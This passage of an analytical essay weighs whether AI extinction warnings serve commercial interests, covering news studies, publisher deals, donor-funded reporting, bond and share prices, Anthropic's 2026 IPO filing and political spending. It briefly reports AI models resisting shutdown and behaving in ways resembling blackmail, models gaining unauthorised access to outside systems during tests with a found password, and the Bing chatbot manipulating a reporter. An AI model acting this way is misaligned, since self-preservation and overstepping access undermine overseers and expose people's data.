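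The share was 9 percent in Europe and the Middle East and lowest in Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 percent versus 6.8 percent).

GPT-4o was much less accurate at this task, scoring 0.60 overall, so Allaham and colleagues reported only the six categories in which it found at least 70 percent of the true cases. In some of those categories, more than a third of its matches were wrong. If it found 70 percent of the true existential-risk cases and only 60 percent of its matches were right, the real share would be about 6 percent instead of 7. Errors of that size wouldn't make a small category large. The two studies used the same database and months, so their agreement should count for little more than a single result.

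For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), researchers used software to detect language about danger in articles about AI. The share of articles containing such language rose from 37.7 percent before ChatGPT's release to 44.8 percent afterwards, and the share containing warning language tripled. These figures cover danger of every kind. The researchers also noticed more references to "AI risks" without specifying any. Concern about losing control of AI is older than ChatGPT. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites an analysis by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz of 30 years of New York Times coverage, which found that this fear grew alongside hopes for AI in healthcare.

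Stories about existential risk may also make up a larger share of what people read about AI than of what is published. In 2023 Steve Rose, an editor at the Guardian, said that a collection of worst-case AI scenarios had attracted five times as many readers as a collection of best-case ones. If 3 percent of AI articles were about existential risk and each got five times as many readers as other AI articles, they would account for about 13 percent of all reading of AI articles. Rose was comparing only two articles, so the true multiplier could be far from five.

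Both counts end in October 2024, almost two years before Coxon's resignation. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described an "online panic" among people who had just discovered that leading AI researchers give numerical estimates of the risk of human extinction. The share of AI news about extinction was probably much higher that month, but we can't estimate how much from the older figures.

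### Who gets quoted

Studies that count the sources in news stories have found that AI companies strongly influence news about AI. Nielsen reviews this work in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, which he wrote as director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. A team there had studied British coverage in 2018 and tied nearly 60 percent of articles to industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Canadian researchers found few critical voices in their country's established media, and a review of 30 published studies found that coverage of AI was largely positive.

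Most of this research predates ChatGPT, and newer studies describe a more sceptical press. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three leading American dailies, found that coverage was generally cautious and emphasised everyday uses over speculation. Coverage was more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were those who developed or sold it. Outside voices may make articles more critical, or reporters may not seek out critics for stories about minor product updates, which would have been positive anyway.

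Researchers from Manchester and Groningen examined AI coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that they found more tension and uncertainty than the usual complaint about hype would suggest, along with a recurring assumption that AI's advance was inevitable. That assumption could suit both companies that want customers to buy now and campaigners who want governments to act now.

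Emphasising safety didn't make Anthropic the main subject of AI news in 2025, which is some evidence that warning about AI isn't a reliable way to get press coverage. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* reports that, in 12,000 articles from that year, OpenAI received 22 percent of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic 4 percent. Among AI leaders, Sam Altman received 33 percent and Dario Amodei 4 percent. Carma sells media measurement, and the comparison doesn't adjust for the much larger number of people who used ChatGPT. Altman has also warned about extinction, so the figures don't compare a leader who warns about AI with one who doesn't.

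### What companies get for letting reporters in

Reporters need to see new systems early and speak to the people who build them. Under an *embargo*, a company gives reporters information in advance in exchange for a promise not to publish before an agreed time. This gives reporters time to prepare and produces a burst of stories on the day the company chooses. Exclusive interviews and private demonstrations involve a similar trade, and the resulting coverage can be alarming or reassuring.

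In February 2019 OpenAI let several reporters try GPT-2, an early text generator, before announcing that it would hold back the full version for fear of misuse. Wired's story that day had the headline *The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public*. The early access helped spread a warning and the impression that OpenAI had built something powerful.

The New York Times published a profile of Anthropic in 2023 on the day the company launched its Claude 2 chatbot, as Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley point out in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (2024). The profile described employees who worried obsessively about AI and included a prediction of a 20 percent chance of imminent doom, but it also relayed Anthropic's claim that its training method made its chatbot misbehave less often than others. Readers could come away more worried about AI and with a better opinion of Anthropic.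 The timing suggests that the company and the newspaper coordinated, although it doesn't show that Anthropic influenced what the reporter wrote.

The same reporter, Kevin Roose, had embarrassed Microsoft five months earlier with a front-page story about how creepy the new chatbot in its Bing search engine was. Microsoft wanted publicity for the product and had given a small group of testers, including Roose, access to it. The chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft's chief technology officer later called the article one of the most-read in the newspaper's history.

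A company that controls a demonstration has more control over the news coverage of it. In December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to respond in real time to speech and to objects on a table. Google later acknowledged making the video with still images and written prompts. The video encouraged enthusiastic coverage at first, then stories about how it had been edited.

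Campaigners also use access. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues note that the Center for AI Safety launched its one-sentence statement on extinction in the New York Times in May 2023. Coxon's early interview with Mills likewise gave one reporter a head start on an alarming story.

Losing access is harder to document. Karen Hao, who profiled OpenAI for MIT Technology Review in 2020, has said that the company was unhappy with the article and refused to talk to her for three years. Such a refusal could lead other reporters to soften their coverage, but Hao went on to write *Empire of AI* (2025), a highly critical book about the company.

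The threat of losing access probably affects coverage more than the known cases suggest. A reporter who loses access can write about it, but one who removes a harsh paragraph to keep an interview has no reason to tell anyone, and the finished article looks like any other friendly article.

### Money from AI companies

Many news organisations now have business relationships with the AI companies they cover. In a licensing deal, a publisher lets an AI company use its articles in return for money, access to the company's software or both. By January 2025 OpenAI had ties to 19 publishers and news organisations, including the Associated Press, The Atlantic and Le Monde, according to Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025). The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI's deal with the Journal's owner, News Corp, could be worth more than $250 million over five years.

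A publisher that hopes to renew such a deal has a reason to avoid offending the AI company, while one without a deal may have the opposite interest. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and it stands to gain if courts and the public see AI companies as reckless. Both interests could affect how willing an outlet is to believe the worst of an AI company, though neither directly concerns extinction.

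Some outlets that made deals have still published damaging stories. Vox ran Kelsey Piper's reports on OpenAI's exit agreements in May 2024, less than two weeks before its parent company announced a licensing deal with OpenAI. The Atlantic announced its own deal the same day and published an article by one of its editors calling such arrangements a "devil's bargain". These cases show that deals don't always prevent critical coverage, but they can't rule out a milder effect, such as an editor assigning fewer investigations.

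In 2025 OpenAI agreed to fund four of Axios' local newsrooms, in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville. According to Nieman Lab, this was the first time OpenAI had funded newsrooms directly. Axios' chief executive, Jim VandeHei, had recently criticised "the welfare-state mentality of companies begging OpenAI and Google for money". In July 2026 OpenAI executives gave Axios an exclusive about the company's other support for journalism, so OpenAI was by then a funder, a source and a subject. Two months later, Axios told readers that AI's own builders believed the technology could destroy us. The funding evidently didn't stop Axios from covering the risk of extinction, though it may have affected smaller decisions.

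That exclusive, Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026), was about the American Journalism Project, a charity that supports local newsrooms. OpenAI promised it another $5 million and $3 million in technology credits over two years. An OpenAI executive said that the company valued such partnerships because they "demonstrate that the technology can benefit society". The executive was openly stating an interest in good news about AI, but did not demand favourable reporting.

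OpenAI and Microsoft also fund a $10 million programme run by the Lenfest Institute, a journalism charity. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024) reports that half the money is for grants and half for software credits. Each of the first five recipients, which included the Philadelphia Inquirer and the Seattle Times, was to hire an AI fellow for two years. The investigative outlet ProPublica joined later and planned to use AI to sort tips from readers, according to the Lenfest Institute. The fellows build tools and don't report on AI companies. A newsroom that depends on these tools may see more of AI's benefits, but it would also see the mistakes first-hand.

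AI companies that fund journalism can stop paying. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that Facebook and Google each committed more than $250 million to journalism over three years, and that Facebook's parent company later ended most of its arrangements. The head of the American Journalism Project agreed that AI companies might do the same. A newsroom that has used a grant to hire staff has more to lose from annoying the company than it did before the grant.

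AI companies and their owners don't need to pay a newsroom to influence which stories spread. In March 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, bought X, the social network he already owned. Musk has warned that AI could kill everyone but has also built a company to develop it, so it isn't obvious which claims about AI risk he would want X to promote.

### Money from donors worried about AI

Donors who worry about AI risk also pay for journalism. The best-known route is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit launched in 2022 that places early-career reporters in newsrooms for several months. The center says it has supported more than 50 journalists and funded reporting at outlets including Bloomberg, Time and the Guardian. It also publishes its own outlet, Transformer.

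The dispute over Tarbell's funding began in October 2025, when NBC News published a story about legal threats OpenAI had sent to nonprofits that criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC because a Tarbell fellow had written the story. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, helps fund Tarbell and appeared in the story. NBC added a note about the connection. According to Tani, OpenAI was frustrated by who had paid for the reporting rather than by the reporting itself.

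Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also funds Tarbell. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it between $100,000 and $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The Examiner reports that NBC took on its Tarbell fellow a month before announcing major layoffs. Donors can therefore increase coverage of AI without suggesting stories, by paying for a reporter when the newsroom is cutting its own.

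Tarbell says it keeps a strict firewall between its funding and its fellows' work. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company told Tani that the newsrooms' editors direct the fellows. Coefficient Giving says it has no involvement in coverage decisions. Tani adds that fellows have written positive stories about AI and critical ones about OpenAI and Anthropic. But he thinks editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view on the story. His outlet, Semafor, had a Tarbell fellow but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

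A donor can influence who becomes an AI reporter even if a firewall stops it from changing articles. People who already worry about AI may be more likely to apply for the fellowship, as in the example of graduates choosing safety research. Tarbell also says it has funded 12-month extensions for some fellows at their host outlets. A fellow who wants an extension has some reason to please Tarbell, even if nobody there mentions coverage.

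Neither side has shown how much the money changes what newsrooms publish. Researchers could compare fellows' articles with those of colleagues on the same beat, and check what both had written before the fellowship began. For licensing deals, they could compare outlets that signed with similar outlets that didn't. Suppose critical articles fell from 40 to 32 percent of AI coverage at outlets that signed, and from 40 to 35 percent at those that didn't. The deals might then explain 3 of the 8 percentage points of decline at the outlets that signed. This comparison would still be imperfect, because publishers already friendly to AI companies would probably be more willing to sign.

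### The "AI panic" critique and the reporters' reply

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies technology journalism, has made the most detailed case that the press rewards alarm. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues use "AI Panic Marketing" for AI companies' practice of telling the public how powerful and dangerous their products are. They use "Panic-as-a-Business" for groups in the effective altruism movement that warn of extinction and ask for money to prevent it. They argue that journalists spread the panic because frightening stories attract readers and take little time to write, and because news outlets copy one another. They link the resulting alarm to a rush of legislation in American states, where the number of AI bills rose from over 90 in mid-2023 to nearly 600 by April 2024.

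Their evidence on journalists' rewards is mostly anecdotes about popular articles. Besides Rose's comparison and the Bing story, they cite a 2023 essay warning of "God-like AI", which was the Financial Times' most-read story on the day it appeared. These examples show that alarm can attract readers, but controlled trials of headlines are better evidence of how often it does.

An open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec interviewed early signatories and found that most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes some passages warned of. Many cared more about existing problems, and one disagreed with almost every line of the letter. A reporter who presented the signatories as experts predicting doom would have misled readers, even if every signature was real.

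The paper's claim that existential risk gets most of the attention is much less convincing. In the global count, existential risk appeared in 7 percent of the articles that reported harms. That count averages nearly three years of news, so it could hide a spike in the spring of 2023, and it understates the influence of front pages. Even so, the 7 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that extinction crowded out everything else. Experiments summarised in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* also found that stories about existential risk did not distract people from AI's immediate harms.

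The critique comes from people with their own policy interests. The Abundance Institute, which published the paper, promotes new technologies and employs Taylor Barkley, one of the three authors, as its director of public policy. Another author, Adam Thierer, is a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. They warn that fear of AI could lead to rules that block useful innovation, and make recommendations to politicians. These interests don't refute their argument, but it warrants the same scrutiny as the claims of a nonprofit that warns about AI risk.

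In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Weiss-Blatt urges reporters to ask who is giving a warning, which ideas shaped it and who pays for the person's work. But she doesn't apply those questions evenly. She says optimists build AI while "doomsayers" try to stop them, so the two groups "are not the same". However, a builder's investors have at least as much to gain from favourable coverage as a campaigner's donors have from alarm.

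For the same article, she asked several AI journalists why coverage of AI had become so much more extreme than coverage of social media. Some of their answers support her. Matthew Hutson of The New Yorker said that people pay more attention to threatening news, and Ryan Heath, then at Axios, wasn't surprised that negative scenarios got more clicks. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica blamed a lifetime of science fiction, which would make AI takeover seem plausible even if reporters gained nothing from writing about it.

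Other answers amounted to a defence of the coverage. Karen Hao said that long-term worries grow out of harms people can already see. Hutson argued that AI differs from earlier technologies because it could act on its own. Will Knight of Wired stressed that nobody knows what AI will do. Heath added that one of the main purposes of news is to hold people to account, and that congratulating a company on its achievements doesn't do this. On this view, reporters sound worried because the technology is worrying, and they would be failing at their jobs if they ignored that.

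Journalists have an obvious reason to prefer that explanation, since few would tell an interviewer that they frighten people for clicks. But the timing of some coverage supports it. Danger language became more common after the release of ChatGPT, and the wave of extinction stories in September 2026 followed a real resignation and several real break-ins by AI agents. Coxon's post had also reached a huge audience before Axios covered the panic, so editors could see that readers cared about the subject before assigning a story.

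Editors who follow events still have plenty of choice. Companies and campaigners schedule many of those events, such as product launches and open letters, and the 2018 British study tied most AI stories to industry news. Public concern can also come partly from earlier coverage, as in an availability cascade, so an editor who says she is only responding to readers may be responding to worries that her own paper helped create.

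### Why an editor chose a story

A content study can count a newspaper's articles about AI and extinction, but the count doesn't show why the editor published them. The count for a month would be ten whether the editor wanted subscriptions, had read the research and thought her readers should know about it, was copying a competitor, or had accepted an exclusive on condition that it ran that week.

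Finding the reason requires information from inside the newsroom. The most useful record would be a list of every AI story that reporters proposed, showing which ones editors rejected. If an editor accepted 8 of 10 alarming proposals and 8 of 10 reassuring ones, she added no slant, however alarming the published coverage was. If she accepted 8 alarming proposals and only 2 reassuring ones, the alarming stories might have had better evidence, or she might have chosen them to attract traffic. Her messages to reporters about the rejected stories could help show which explanation is right, provided she wrote down her real reasons.

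## Market prices, company filings and political spending

Critics who call AI doom a sales pitch usually mean that it is aimed at investors. A warning that AI could kill everyone implies that AI will be very powerful, and investors may conclude that the company building it will be worth a fortune. But investors could also treat the danger as a cost, because accidents lead to lawsuits, new regulations and lost customers. Such warnings help a company sell shares only if the first reaction outweighs the second.

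### How a warning could raise or lower a share price

Suppose an AI company will be worth $10 trillion if AI transforms the economy and $500 billion if it doesn't. An investor who puts the chance of a transformation at 10 percent should value the company at $1.45 trillion. Then she reads a warning and comes to believe that the chance is 20 percent, and that a quarter of transformations would end in human extinction. She now sees a 15 percent chance of the $10 trillion outcome, an 80 percent chance of the $500 billion outcome and a 5 percent chance that everyone dies. Her valuation rises to $1.9 trillion, even though extinction would make the shares worthless, along with anything else she could buy.

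Suppose instead that the warning leaves her view of the technology unchanged but convinces her there is a 30 percent chance of lawsuits or rules that would halve the company's value. Her valuation falls to about $1.23 trillion. If the warning has both effects, her valuation is about $1.62 trillion, which is still higher than it was before the warning.

The sales-pitch argument doesn't assume that anyone is lying. Founders often boast that their products will transform civilisation, so people who distrust advertising may discount the claim. They may be readier to believe that a product is powerful if its founder says it frightens her. Holding back a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, can also make it seem powerful. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence argued that dangerous AI would force companies and governments to buy AI for defence. If he is right, a founder's warnings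 also make her product harder to refuse.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses the term "deep hype" for promises about a future so distant and vague that nobody can yet verify them. According to the paper, such promises sustain attention and investment for longer than ordinary hype. The paper links this to venture capital, which funds companies long before they make a profit and so depends on stories about the future. Investors can also present an extreme gamble as a moral duty when the company they back promises to safeguard humanity. But the paper is theoretical, based on what AI leaders have said and written, and doesn't test whether deep hype led any investor to pay more.

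The usual reply is that a company with enough paying customers doesn't need to frighten anyone. Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). When Peck asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse, Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said "No" and added that the question didn't come up in his meetings. Singh agreed that investors were focused on revenue, but he also said the publicity was what a company wants when pitching an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public.

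The reply works better for 2026 than for 2021, when Anthropic's founders quickly raised hundreds of millions of dollars without a product on sale. Even in 2026, revenue alone couldn't justify the company's valuation. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic's November share sale, buyers were paying about 22 times a full year's revenue at that rate. They were betting on growth, so their expectations of how powerful AI would become still mattered. But a record of rising sales can support the same bet without alarming regulators.

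Other analysts described danger as a financial risk to AI companies. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, told Peck that he worried far less about AI ending humanity than about operational or security failures. His example was CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a large part of its market value after releasing a faulty software update. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the L.A. Times that the more immediate question was how misbehaving models might affect Anthropic's ability to grow. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against the long-term benefit of humanity. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to value its shares at a discount.

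These analysts may not disagree. Investors could be unmoved by warnings of extinction, or even think they flatter the company, and still sell their shares if an AI agent broke into a customer's computers. A company that wanted to please them would speak freely about distant, general dangers and say little about specific, recent ones. A few quotations can't establish that companies do this, but OpenAI's old exit agreements gave former staff the same incentive.

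### What bond and share prices reveal

Prices are better evidence than quotations in one respect, because investors lose money when they trade on a mistaken belief. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked for beliefs about AI in the yields on US government bonds (the annual return the bonds offer a buyer). In theory, long-term yields should rise if people start to expect either enormous wealth or extinction, which Andrews and Farboodi call "bliss" and "doom". Someone who expects to be far richer in twenty years, or dead, has little reason to save, so borrowers must offer more to attract her money.

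One study measured how bond yields changed from 15 trading days before to 15 trading days after each of 15 major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. It compared the average change with the averages for 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates. Yields on many bonds fell by about 0.12 percentage points around the releases. For bonds lasting 10 to 30 years, a change that large would occur by chance about 2 or 3 percent of the time, assuming the release dates were unrelated to other news affecting bonds.

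On this theory, the average release led investors to expect slower growth, to think doom and bliss less likely, or both. Andrews and Farboodi stress that bond prices can't separate doom from bliss, because both affect prices in the same way. If changed beliefs about these extremes explained the whole fall, each release cut investors' estimate of their combined annual probability by about 0.21 percentage points, or roughly 3 points over all 15. That estimate must then have started at 3 percent or more, unless other news kept raising it. This seems high if, according to Sarma, investors never ask about the subject.

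The result also depends on which releases are included. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the exercise with 47 models released between late 2022 and 2025, including 23 "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one. Across all 47 releases, the net change was roughly zero. The size of the reaction didn't depend noticeably on how good a model was, or on whether forecasters had brought forward their dates for AGI. If bond investors were revising their beliefs about extinction, one would expect those two factors to matter most.

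Both studies measured reactions to new products, whereas *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) examined news about risk. Shen began with 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 and kept the 7,787 that contained both an AI term and a risk term. Software grouped these into 18 topics, and Shen dropped four that had little to do with harm from AI. Shen then matched the other 14 to the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Allaham and colleagues had used to count news stories. Four categories had matching topics: privacy and security, misinformation, misuse, and socioeconomic and environmental harm.

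For each of the four, Shen estimated how strongly each company's shares moved with unexpected changes in the amount of coverage. Shen then tested whether investors demanded a higher average return for holding the more sensitive shares, which is what economists mean by a "priced" risk. Only misinformation was reliably priced. The shares that responded most positively to misinformation coverage earned between 0.49 and 0.57 percent a month more than those that responded least positively, after adjusting for other known influences on returns.

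The category name "misinformation" is misleading, because its coverage peaked mainly when there was news about AI policy, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act or an American executive order. Shen suggests that such news makes future rules clearer, and that investors want compensation for holding companies that do badly when the rules are uncertain. This would fit the view that investors see AI risk as a cost, since regulation is one of the costs. But Shen settled on the explanation after seeing the results, and the misinformation measure came from part of a single topic.

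The study doesn't test extinction claims. These fall under AI system safety, a category that matched none of the 14 topics closely enough to enter the analysis. The sample included an article whose headline reported an AI pioneer's fear of human extinction, but a few such stories would have little effect on results drawn from thousands about hackers, jobs and data centres.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) does include extinction, but it is a theoretical model. AI agents wrote most of the paper, and Chen admits in a preface he wrote himself that one of its propositions, about blocking AI development, is incorrect as written. In the model, ordinary investors fear a sudden leap in AI that would take away some of their income. They buy AI shares as partial insurance because those shares would pay more after such a leap. If there is a 1 percent chance of a leap each year, AI shares cost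 26.5 times their annual dividends and other shares cost 13.3 times theirs. If one leap in five would cause extinction, the figure for AI shares drops to 20.5, because investors would not be alive to benefit from the insurance.

On those numbers alone, it seems an AI company should warn investors about losing their jobs and not mention extinction. But a single warning could make a leap seem both more likely and more deadly. Suppose investors go from expecting a 0.5 percent annual chance of a leap, with no risk of extinction, to expecting a 1 percent chance, with a 20 percent risk of extinction. In Chen's figures, AI shares then rise from 15.5 times dividends to 20.5. The sales-pitch argument is therefore coherent in theory, at least for fears that make AI look more powerful, but these figures don't show whether anyone buys shares for this reason.

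### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Reuters saw a version in September. About 80 of its 261 pages covered risks and 48 described the business, according to the Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. When Anthropic published the document on 26 October, the risk section had grown to 93 of 335 pages. SpaceX, which owns xAI and had listed in June, devoted 38 pages to risks.

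Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for the one in Meta's IPO filing. But length is a poor measure of alarm. The second-longest section in Mills's comparison, at 50,400 words, came from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company whose technology is not widely seen as a threat to civilisation. Much of Anthropic's section also covers ordinary business problems, such as keeping key staff and paying for computing power the company might not need.

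The wording of the risk factors in Anthropic's S-1 filing was less ordinary. The company wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or let it operate with a high degree of autonomy. It said that models had shown behaviour "resembling blackmail", including attempts to resist being shut down. It also warned that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. The company acknowledged that people inside it share the concern about existential risk, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

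Most of these warnings describe harm to the company. In its prospectus, Anthropic wrote that a serious accident involving any company's AI could bring "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses that could adversely affect our business", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic also presented safety as a selling point, saying it believed that "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* reports.

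Companies also have strong legal reasons to list every danger they can think of. American rules require a company selling shares to describe the important factors that make the shares risky. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the offering document misstates or omits an important fact, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. A company is much less likely to be sued for overstating a remote danger. Jay Ritter, an IPO expert at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common.

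Anthropic would have been especially exposed to shareholder lawsuits if it had left extinction out of its prospectus. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, and Hubinger had given his own figure only weeks earlier. Any lawyer suing for disappointed shareholders would have quoted both. Anthropic's lawyers would therefore have wanted the warning included whether executives believed it, doubted it or valued it as branding. By the odds rule, the warning should barely change a reader's view of the danger or of the company's motives. The website The State of AI rightly argues that talk of existential risk had carried little risk for Anthropic and been commercially useful, whereas the company can be held liable for what it says in a prospectus, but that liability mainly punishes saying too little.

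The same liability makes specific facts in the filing more credible. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. Investors could sue over either the alarming statement or the reassuring one if it turned out to be false.

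Mills considered these the wildest risk factors in IPO history, but Mowshowitz thought the filing played the danger down "quite a lot". He says Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats the problem of controlling AI mostly as a routine technical matter. He thinks the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible, and says it understated its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The two readings are compatible, because Mills judged Anthropic against other companies and Mowshowitz judged it against his own belief that AI could well kill everyone.

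If Mowshowitz is right, the filing is evidence against the sales-pitch argument. A company that thought talk of extinction would excite investors could have emphasized it in the 335-page filing, but this one used muted language. However, legal drafting tends to mute any subject, and investors had already heard Amodei describe the risk vividly. The company could rely on his essays and interviews to excite investors and use the prospectus to reassure cautious buyers.

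### What the share sale can and can't show

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company sold them for $83 each, above its planned range of $70 to $78, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). They opened at $111.50 and closed the day at $97.17, 17 percent above the offering price. Altimeter Capital, an early investor, had asked to buy $5 billion worth.

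Anthropic's share price of $83 doesn't show whether the warnings lowered the price, raised it or had no effect, because no one observed what buyers would have paid without them. If buyers would have paid $95 for an Anthropic whose leaders had never mentioned extinction, the warnings lowered the price by $12 a share, but if they would have paid $70, the warnings raised it by $13.

The comparison also depends on the starting point. The shares sold above the price range that Anthropic had set shortly before, but the sale valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, a quarter less than the $2 trillion that the L.A. Times had reported it was seeking in September. The first-day rise was ordinary. According to Ritter's records, American IPOs since 1980 have gained a little under 20 percent on average on their first day, partly because companies and their banks tend to set the offering price low.

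Plenty of other news could have moved the price. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index had fallen more than 11 percent since early October. An Associated Press report carried by WPXI describes the sudden removal of Nvidia's chief executive in a possible spying scandal, and the election of a Congress likely to regulate AI more strictly. Other news could have pushed the price up, since Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year had risen 1,300 percent. An IPO price also doesn't measure what investors in general think, because those most worried about AI can stay away and leave the enthusiasts to set the price.

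Amodei's remarks at the opening bell were mostly reassuring. He promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that AI systems are safe and "will remain under human control", and he talked about curing diseases. This suggests that he didn't think fear was supporting the share price, but only weakly, because the company had already sold its shares at $83 and he was also speaking to regulators, customers and staff.

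A better test would follow prices over hours instead of months. Anthropic and OpenAI were private when Coxon resigned in September, but people were already betting on Anthropic's eventual value in prediction markets. Mowshowitz used those markets to estimate that disappointing third-quarter revenue cut the company's expected value by about 4 percent. Researchers could check how the same markets moved in the hours after Coxon's post, before other news arrived, and do the same for other warnings. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, they could also compare days when its staff warn about extinction with days when it discloses a break-in by one of its models. If investors treat distant danger as a sign of power and recent accidents as a cost, the shares should rise on days with warnings and fall on days with disclosures.

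### When investors write the warning

Investors also produce claims about AI risk. On 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a firm that sells market analysis to subscribers, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. The firm's founder, James van Geelen, wrote the essay with Alap Shah, a technology investor. It is written as a report from June 2028, when AI has replaced so many office workers that unemployment is above 10 percent and share prices have fallen by more than a third. The two men called it a scenario, not a prediction.

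The next day, the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell by about 1 percent. American Express and DoorDash, which the essay had described as vulnerable, each lost about 7 percent. Many news reports blamed the essay, but President Trump had also announced higher tariffs over the weekend. IBM lost about 13 percent the same day, after Anthropic said its software could modernise the old code that IBM earns money from maintaining. The essay probably explains more of DoorDash's fall than of the market's.

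Both authors had something to gain from a widely read warning, since attention brings subscribers to a research firm and clients to an investor. Either could also have profited by betting against the companies they named. The fall in prices doesn't show whether they did, and a reader would need their trading records from before publication to know. Short sellers, who make money when a share price drops, routinely publish research attacking companies they have bet against, and some of it has exposed real fraud. A position in the shares would be a reason to check the argument, which readers could do because the essay sets out its reasoning step by step.

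The episode also shows that belief in powerful AI can hurt the companies AI might replace, since the essay did so with little new data. An AI company could repeat the same forecast as evidence that its product works. The same mechanism appears in Chen's model, where fear of displacement makes AI shares more attractive than others.

### Money for and against AI regulation

Campaign money is the clearest record of how much people with a stake in AI will pay to influence politics, though most of it goes toward supporting candidates and rules rather than statements about risk. The largest early fund was Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) launched in August 2025 to oppose what its backers consider excessive regulation of AI. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its main backers included Andreessen Horowitz,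 a venture capital firm that invests in many AI companies, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Meta set up separate committees for state elections, and the New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company was preparing to spend $65 million.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and hoped to raise between $50 million and $75 million. Leading the Future alone had more than six times the amount of Anthropic's donation. These figures predate most of the 2026 campaign, so the final totals for the November elections were higher, and the balance between the two sides may have changed.

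Much of this money paid for advertisements that had nothing to do with AI. One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of advanced AI. Advertisements attacked his past work at Palantir, a data company with contracts for immigration enforcement. A campaign total therefore overstates what a donor spent spreading claims about AI. A closer measure would be the $10 million that Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, said it would spend on advertising for a single national AI policy.

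Critics can tell a bootleggers-and-Baptists story about either side, but Anthropic's gift is hard to classify because the policies the company supports affect it in different ways. It supports disclosure rules for the largest AI developers, which would impose costs on Anthropic. It also supports limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would hold back some of its competitors. The first policy looks more like a costly signal of concern about safety, while a company with no interest in safety might also want the second.

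The gift was a small sacrifice for Anthropic, amounting to less than a tenth of 1 percent of the $30 billion investment round it announced that same week. The company could have recovered the money many times over if the candidates it helped had passed a single favourable law. The same is true of Andreessen Horowitz and Meta. The amounts on both sides are too small, compared with the value of the companies, to show how strongly anyone believes what they say about AI.

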